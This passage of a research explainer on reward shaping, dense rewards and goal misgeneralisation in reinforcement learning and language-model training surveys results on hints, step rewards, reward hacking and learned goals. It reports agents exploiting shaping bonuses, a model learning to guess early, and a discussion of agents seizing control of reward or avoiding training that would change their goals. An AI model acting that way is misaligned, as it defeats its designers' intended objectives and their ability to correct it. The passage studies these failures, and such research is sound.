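where x is the problem, h the hint and y the response. A response that the model often writes with the hint but almost never without it gets a weight close to zero. With exact weights, the average update would be the same as in training without hints, so the training objective would remain the original one. The hints would only make successful responses easier to find. On standard mathematics benchmarks, the method improved accuracy by 3.9 points on average over GRPO.

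A model may need very few hinted successes to learn to solve hard problems. In a controlled experiment in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), hard problems contained four difficult decisions, and GRPO solved 99.1% of the easy problems and none of the hard ones. The proposed method gave hints where they were needed and learned only from hinted responses that a checker had verified. It reached 99.5% on the hard problems when tested without hints, after accepting an average of only 7.4 hinted responses per training run. So few were enough because the same difficult decisions came up in many problems. Training directly on the reference solutions, which contained systematic errors, reached at most 12.8%.

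Imitating reference solutions can hurt a model even when the solutions are correct. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reproduce solutions written by a stronger model. The share of training problems it could solve within eight attempts rose from 29.2% to 60.9%, but its single-attempt accuracy on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from 51.0% to 9.8%.

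*Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the model write its own solutions with part of the reference as a hint. Before reinforcement learning begins, the model learns to reproduce the correct ones, together with those it found without hints. On three sets of competition problems, this preparation led to faster learning and higher final accuracy than starting from the original model. Preparing the model only with solutions it had found without hints also sped up early learning, but led to lower final accuracy. Imitating the human-written solutions directly worked much worse. Reinforcement learning itself uses no hints, so it keeps the original prompts and reward, and its training objective needs no correction.

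### Rewards for steps

Instead of moving the starting point, the designer can pay for progress within a response. *Rewarding Progress* proposes that the reward for a step should be the change in the chance of success under the prover:

V(after the step) − V(before the step)

When the researchers used such scores to guide a search through possible answers, accuracy was more than 8% higher than with scores for finished answers only.

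This formula is a potential difference with γ = 1 and the prover's chance of success as the potential. But in the update that Prakash and Buvanesh describe, each step gets credit for the final answer and for its own change in potential, but not for the later changes that would cancel it, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't apply.

For example, suppose a problem has an elegant solution and a laborious one. The prover succeeds 30% of the time after starting on the elegant solution and 90% after starting on the laborious one. For the model in training, these rates are 100% and 80%. The reward for the final answer favours the elegant start by 0.2, and the step reward favours the laborious start by 0.6. If the step reward has a weight above 1/3, the update pushes the model towards the laborious solution, even though the model succeeds less often that way. VinePPO avoids this because it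 measures the model's own chance of success, which is a more precise way to compute the update for the original reward.

Fu and colleagues instead reward progress along a reference solution. A language model extracts a list of intermediate results from the solution, and a language model judge counts how many of them a response has reached. The reward for each segment of the response is the increase in this count. A response that gets the right answer by a different route is credited with every result on the list, so it isn't penalized for taking a shortcut.

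A failed response keeps the points it has earned, unlike in potential-based shaping. Fu and colleagues prove that the best policies are still the same as under the original reward if some policy always reaches the correct answer. Such a policy earns the full count every time, and any policy that sometimes fails earns less on average. If no policy always succeeds, the guarantee no longer holds, and the same trade-off arises as in the ten-test example.

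The benefit should grow with the length of the task. If a solution requires n intermediate results and the model obtains each with probability p, the signal-to-noise ratio of an update based only on the final answer is proportional to p^(n/2). With p = 0.5, increasing n from 10 to 20 makes this ratio 32 times smaller. The researchers tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model on artificial word problems of different lengths. The table shows success rates after training on 400 million tokens.

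| Reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical correctness of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Reference points, one score per response | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Reference points, one score per segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Rewarding logically correct segments did less than half as well as the plain reward on the shortest problems. A model can earn such a reward with true statements that bring it no closer to the answer, and adding the reward may change which policy is best. Reference points helped most on the longer problems, where the model learned little from the final answer alone.

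On real mathematics problems, training with reference points led to lower accuracy than GRPO on the 2025 AIME (53.5% vs. 56.0%) but higher accuracy on another competition (37.9% vs. 35.4%).

The researchers also trained a model on problems that it had failed in all 16 attempts, with a limit of either 4,000 or 8,000 tokens per response. When they later allowed 16,000 tokens, the model trained with the shorter limit did better. The one trained with 8,000 tokens had learned to stop reasoning early and guess. Fu and colleagues suggest that it could sometimes finish within its limit, which encouraged it to be quick. With 4,000 tokens, a correct answer was out of reach, so the model could earn reward only for intermediate results, which is exactly the case that the proof excludes.

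Both versions did better than POPE on these problems. But Fu and colleagues describe POPE as including an instruction not to restate the partial solution, and Qu and colleagues had found that this instruction weakens learning. If Fu and colleagues tested that version, the comparison understates what POPE can do.

### Potentials for agents that act in several turns

A language model can also be an agent that takes many actions before it succeeds or fails. In ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, it might have to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. If it opens the right cabinet but later fails the task, GRPO penalises that useful action as much as the useless ones.

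*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates potentials from the group of attempts itself. The potential Φ of a situation is the average discounted return from all visits to it, and two visits count as the same situation if the agent sees exactly the same text. An action that leads from s to s′ is worth γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Suppose visits to the closed cabinet have an average return of 0.4, and visits to the open one 0.7. With γ = 1, opening the cabinet is worth 0.3, even in an attempt that fails later. Walking from the closed cabinet to a countertop with an average return of 0.2 is worth −0.2.

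Zheng and colleagues state that their method doesn't preserve the best policy in the way that potential-based shaping does. It never adds these differences to the reward. It rescales them by comparing them with those of other actions in the same situation, and then adds them to an existing score for each action, with a weight of

β(1 − success rate)^α

The weight is largest when no attempt in the group succeeds. But every return is then zero, apart from any penalties for invalid actions, so the potentials and their differences are zero too. The method can spread credit from a few successes to useful actions in failed attempts, but like VinePPO, it can't create a signal when there are no successes.

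With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, agents trained this way completed 93.0% of familiar household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 90.2% for GiGPO, the method it builds on, and 92.8% for the newer HGPO. On unfamiliar tasks they completed 88.7%, compared with 90.2% for HGPO. In an online shopping task, they succeeded 75.0% of the time, compared with 71.5% for HGPO. With a larger model, both GiGPO and HGPO outperformed them on unfamiliar household tasks. These results come from evaluating each trained model with three random seeds, which doesn't show how much they would vary between training runs, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

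Giving the potentials full weight regardless of the success rate lowered success on familiar tasks to 87.6%, below the 89.7% achieved with the action score alone. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the extra signal adds noise on tasks the agent already does well.

### Partial credit when no program works

For programs, the simplest dense reward is the share of tests passed. It comes with no guarantee, as the ten-test example showed, and it gave no lasting benefit in Li and colleagues' experiments. They also examined the case this reward is meant for, in which none of the model's programs is fully correct.

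They took 392 such problems and obtained a correct program for each from a stronger model. One small update based on partial credit barely changed the correct program's probability. When they added a rewritten version of the correct program to the group, the same kind of update raised the probability noticeably.

To find out why, they had a language model sort the failed programs into nearly correct ones, which needed only a small fix, and ones that took the wrong approach. In one problem, a program with the wrong approach passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. In 116 of the 318 problems with both kinds of program, a program with the wrong approach passed more tests than the best nearly correct one. In 57.4% of the 392 problems, the update would have made at least one program with the wrong approach more likely and at least one nearly correct program less likely.

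Partial credit may still help a model get started. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested families of artificial programming problems that a model couldn't solve even in many attempts. Li and colleagues report that this work used the share of tests passed as the reward during a warm-up, then switched to all-or-nothing reward. On some families, the reward stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly until the model solved almost every problem. Li and colleagues had found no advantage from the same switch in their own models, which succeeded often from the start. But the recipe also included replaying old experience, ordering problems by difficulty and letting the model check its work, so the warm-up may not fully explain the improvement.

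## Whether altered training alters the learned goal

A training aid can do harm in two ways. It can make a different policy optimal, which designers can often check by calculation. It can also change what a system pursues after limited training, even if the optimal policy stays the same. Only experiments can show whether this second effect occurs, and few have tested it directly.

### A milestone worth staying at

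*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that in some environments even a small reward for a necessary step towards the goal leads to the worst possible outcome.

The model has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with probability ε and takes the agent to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a reward of M and sends it back to the common state. The task never ends, and the designer wants the highest average reward per step.

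If M is 100 and ε is 0.01, a round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99. The designer might then raise the reward in the intermediate state from −1 to 5, because the agent has to pass through it.

| What the agent does | Average original reward | Average changed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps making round trips to the goal | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stays in the intermediate state | −1 | 5 |

The best policy is now to stay in the intermediate state forever, which is the worst policy under the original reward. Any reward above about 0.99 in that state has the same effect, because the agent gives up that reward for about 100 steps each time it goes to the goal.

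Marklund and colleagues describe this mistake as conflating reward with value. Apart from scale and a constant, the changed reward is

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

where r is the original reward, V* measures how much future reward each state leads to, and β is the degree of conflation. They prove that for any fixed minimum β, however small, the best policy under r̂ stays in the intermediate state if M is large enough and ε small enough. With the numbers above, a β of about 0.02 is enough.

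The failure depends on two conditions. The states with high reward must be hard to visit often, and other states must have high value and be easy to visit often, yet give a reward well below average. The corridor with a bonus for each junction doesn't meet the second condition, because the agent can't stay at a junction and keep collecting the bonus. The theorem covers only the three-state model, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for real tasks.

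Designers who write rewards by hand often conflate reward and value on purpose, to speed up learning. This can also happen by accident when a program learns the reward from people's choices, since a person comparing two short clips may prefer the one that ends in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps this way, a standard method given enough data learns the optimal value function V* instead of the reward r. They point to an agent trained on a learned reward that, in *Montezuma's Revenge*, climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there.

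A potential of 5 in the intermediate state would not cause the problem, because without discounting the agent would get nothing extra for staying there. The optimal value function, V*, is the ideal potential, but using it directly as the reward can lead to very bad behavior.

### Reward functions for self-driving cars

Bradley Knox, a reinforcement learning researcher, argues that shaping is a common source of misaligned rewards in practice. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and judged that 13 clearly used shaping, for example by rewarding a car for staying in the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. Staying in lane is usually good, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

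The researchers examined ten of the papers in detail, and eight used shaping. None of the eight described the shaping reward separately from the true reward or offered any guarantee that the shaping was safe. Only one discussed the harm shaping did, reporting that its cars didn't take the best path partly because they always tried to stay in the centre of the track.

Knox and colleagues distinguish this from a trade-off between two things the designers want. If the designers care about both fuel and safety, burning more fuel to avoid a collision can be worthwhile. But a car that accepts more risk to stay in the centre of its lane gives up safety for something no one wanted.

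They also compared two imaginary drives, one in which the car stays parked and one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison gave the crash a higher return. In an example from Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a car earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 for crashing, so the crash scores 3 and the parked car scores 0. Shaping may not be to blame for all seven cases, because a collision penalty that is too small has the same effect even if progress is part of what the designers want.

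A realistic penalty might teach an untrained agent never to move. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves, which makes the shaping temporary.

Knox generally advises designers to specify how to measure outcomes rather than how to achieve them, which usually means not shaping rewards at all. Designers who want shaping should first write a reward that captures the intended objective, then add the shaping reward as a separate function. The extra reward can serve as a hint, much like a demonstration. The learner may rely on it heavily at first and less as training goes on, while the original reward still defines the task.

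### How rarely a substitute reward is safe

A designer might hope to find a simpler reward that never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

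In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the omitted kitchen can never outweigh a difference in the other two rooms. If the reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together.

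The two-room reward is safe only as long as the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms. Suppose the robot can also choose at random, and one policy cleans the attic on one day in ten and does nothing else. The two-room reward gives this policy 0.1 per day and gives 0 to a policy that always cleans the kitchen, although the kitchen policy is ten times as good. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove more generally that if the set of possible policies includes every small variation on some policy, two unhackable rewards must rank all the policies identically, unless one of them rates every policy equally.

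According to an earlier theorem, for any finite set of policies there is always a reward that keeps some but not all of the original reward's distinctions between them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing technical condition to rule out a degenerate case, without changing the broader conclusions.

Potential-based shaping passes this strict test when the designer handles the ends of episodes correctly, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. The plain bonus of 0.05 per junction fails it, although the best policy in the corridor is still to reach the exit. For example, one policy might always pass 19 junctions and then take a wrong turn, while another fails at the first junction 80% of the time and otherwise reaches the exit. Without discounting, their original returns are 0 and 0.2, but with the bonus they are 0.95 and 0.4. If training stops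 before the agent finds the best policy, its return with the bonus may have risen while its performance on the intended task got worse.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, so it matters little that the dishwashing reward ranks that policy too low. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses. The definition covers substitute rewards that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a substitute is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The corridor bonus would not be hackable in this sense, because the policy that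 maximises it reaches the exit.

### Whether agents come to pursue reward

These results are about which policies score well, but a policy can score well without having the score as its goal. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that agents trained this way will probably not come to value reward above all else.

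Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations the robot used to recognise rubbish, grasp it and drop it in the bin. The robot may later learn that the button produces reward. But training has never strengthened a tendency to pursue the button, so in Turner's view there is no particular reason to expect the robot to press it.

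Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in the training environment, training favours agents that reach red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, such as PPO, and expects generally intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent.

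On this account, a shaping reward helps determine which behaviour training strengthens, and needn't express what the designers value. Turner mentions shaping as the most prominent exception to the usual view that rewards express final preferences. Careless bonuses are still harmful, since a reward for riding in circles strengthens that behaviour whatever the agent's goal.

In the comments on the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that a system that understands the world well will usually get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. He therefore expects gradient descent to select reward-seeking policies over time. Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, answered that task completion and reward may coincide early in training, so an agent could learn to value either or both. If it valued the task and understood its own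 training, it might avoid experiences that would change its goal. Richard Ngo agreed that agents may learn other goals before training converges, but thought Turner had stated the conclusion far too strongly.

In his reply, Lukas Finnveden found Byrnes's scenario plausible if reward and task completion differ only when the agent seizes control of its reward. He found it less plausible if they always differ slightly, because an agent that reasons about reward can then do slightly better almost every time. A shaping bonus that isn't potential-based usually creates such differences, so it could favour agents that track the reward itself. This is an inference, and the discussion included no experiment to test it.

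### How a harmless shaping reward could still matter

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies in every training situation. The corridor with a green lamp over the exit is one such environment. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the set of optimal policies, so it can't remove the ambiguity, but it can influence which of those policies the agent finds.

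Suppose two equally short routes lead to an exit, and a painted line runs along one of them. The designer gives higher potentials to positions on the line. Both routes still have the same return, but an agent that learns from immediate rewards will probably try the line first. Once it reaches the exit that way, it has little reason to explore the other route. A neural network might learn to follow the line rather than look for the exit. If someone then repaints the line to lead into a side room, the agent may follow it there.

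Experiments support parts of this account. In Devlin and Kudenko's two-agent game, random potentials affected which equilibrium the agents reached. Small details can also determine which goal an agent learns. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this result and traced it to the arbitrary choice of colour channel through which the agent learned to detect its goal. A potential function might have a similar effect, but none of these experiments gave agents different potentials and then compared their goals in a new environment.

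### When the wrong goal works in training

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains capable in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the intended one. This can happen even when the reward is correct. In the platform game *CoinRun*, Langosco and colleagues gave agents a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

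An agent can learn to treat a means as an end even without shaping. In one of Langosco and colleagues' tasks, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened and used up one key per chest. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the test reversed that ratio, the agents still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed their reward. The researchers expect agents to learn substitute goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, for example because those goals give more frequent feedback. A bonus for each key would probably have strengthened the habit, but they didn't test one.

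*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where an aid to exploration became the goal. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, and during training it had a partner that already knew the order. The agent learned to follow its partner. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it despite repeated penalties, even though it could observe its own rewards.

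Another of these experiments varied the length of training episodes, which makes it the closest to early termination. In a grid world, an agent earned 1 for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no reward but destroyed a monster on contact. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around during training. In tests of 200 steps, they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. The training episodes ended at a time limit rather than at a failure, but early termination could also keep an agent from ever seeing the later part of a task.

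Narrow starts could also alter the learned goal. If every training episode starts to the left of the goal, an agent that always goes right earns as much reward as one that goes to the goal. *Explore-Go* (2024) has the agent explore at the beginning of each episode, so that the part it learns from starts in more varied places. In a small example, this kept the agent from relying on a background colour that happened to match the best action. It helped in some larger environments but not in others. A later paper on the method, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024), notes that the method effectively changes only the distribution of starting states. Both papers measure how well agents perform in new situations, not which goal they pursue.

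More varied starts help only if they separate the possible goals. In *CoinRun*, an agent could start anywhere in the level and the coin would still be to its right. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues formalize this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Let α be the share of training situations in which an agent could lose substantial reward by pursuing a substitute goal, and suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. If training stops within ε of the highest possible average return, and α is at most ε, then training could produce a policy that pursues the substitute goal everywhere. For example, if 1% of episodes separate the two goals, an agent that ignores the true goal loses at most 0.01 on average. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't show that it is likely.

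One remedy for goal misgeneralisation is to train the agent in the situations where its regret is highest, meaning the gap between its return and the best possible one. An agent that always runs to the corner of a maze has zero regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere, so the method trains the agent on mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The ideal version provably avoids goal misgeneralisation. The practical versions were less prone to it than training on randomly sampled mazes, but didn't always prevent it. The method assumes that designers can train the agent in situations where the intended and unintended goals lead to different behaviour, and that the reward is correct there.

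A start-state curriculum could have the opposite effect. Reverse curriculum generation drops starts from which the agent succeeds less than 10% of the time. If the lamp and the exit were in different places in some starting states, an agent that always went to the lamp would fail from those starts, and the curriculum would drop them even though training on them could have corrected the agent.

### Checking what an agent has learned

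The simplest check is to test the trained agent with the original reward, starting states and termination rules. This reveals whether it collects bonuses without finishing the task, falls over to end the episode and avoid penalties, or succeeds only when it starts near the goal. Knox recommends plotting the original and shaped returns side by side throughout training. If the shaped return rises while the original return stays flat or falls, the agent is probably exploiting the shaping reward.

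Good scores on the original reward don't rule out every problem. If that reward is a poor measure of the intended objective, as in the boat race, the agent can score well and still do the wrong thing. A test of 100 episodes has about a 90% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 episodes. The score also doesn't show whether an agent is heading for the exit or for the lamp above it.

Removing a shaping reward during a test usually changes only the score, because most trained policies act on observations that don't include the reward. To find out whether the agent still depends on the shaping reward, designers have to continue training without it. If the agent then abandons a wasteful habit, the shaping reward was probably sustaining it. If the habit does not lower the agent's remaining reward in the training environment, further training does not discourage it.

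A goal learned early may also survive later training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most of the agents then trained for another 3 million steps, usually with a different object as the goal. Brown and Young tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, placing each pair in a maze and recording which object the agent reached first.

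After the second stage, the agents still favoured features of their first goal, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agents valued the second goal's new feature less than they would have otherwise. An agent might similarly keep pursuing milestones after the designers stop rewarding them. This is an inference, because Brown and Young changed the goal itself rather than a shaping reward.

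The most direct way to identify a learned goal is to test the agent where the possible goals lead to different behaviour. Designers can move the lamp away from the exit, put milestones where they no longer help, supply more keys than chests or let episodes run longer than in training. These tests need a baseline, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident. Langosco and colleagues measured how often that happened by using an invisible coin.

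An agent that fails a test may lack the ability to pass it rather than have the wrong goal. When Shah and colleagues turned their agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which showed that it had lost ability but not what goal it was pursuing. The same difficulty arises if designers switch off early termination and watch a robot that has never practised getting up after a fall.

Even a clear result can be consistent with several goals. An agent that runs past the coin might have learned to move right, or it might have learned to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues had thought of the second explanation, so they could run further tests to compare the two, and the results favoured the first.
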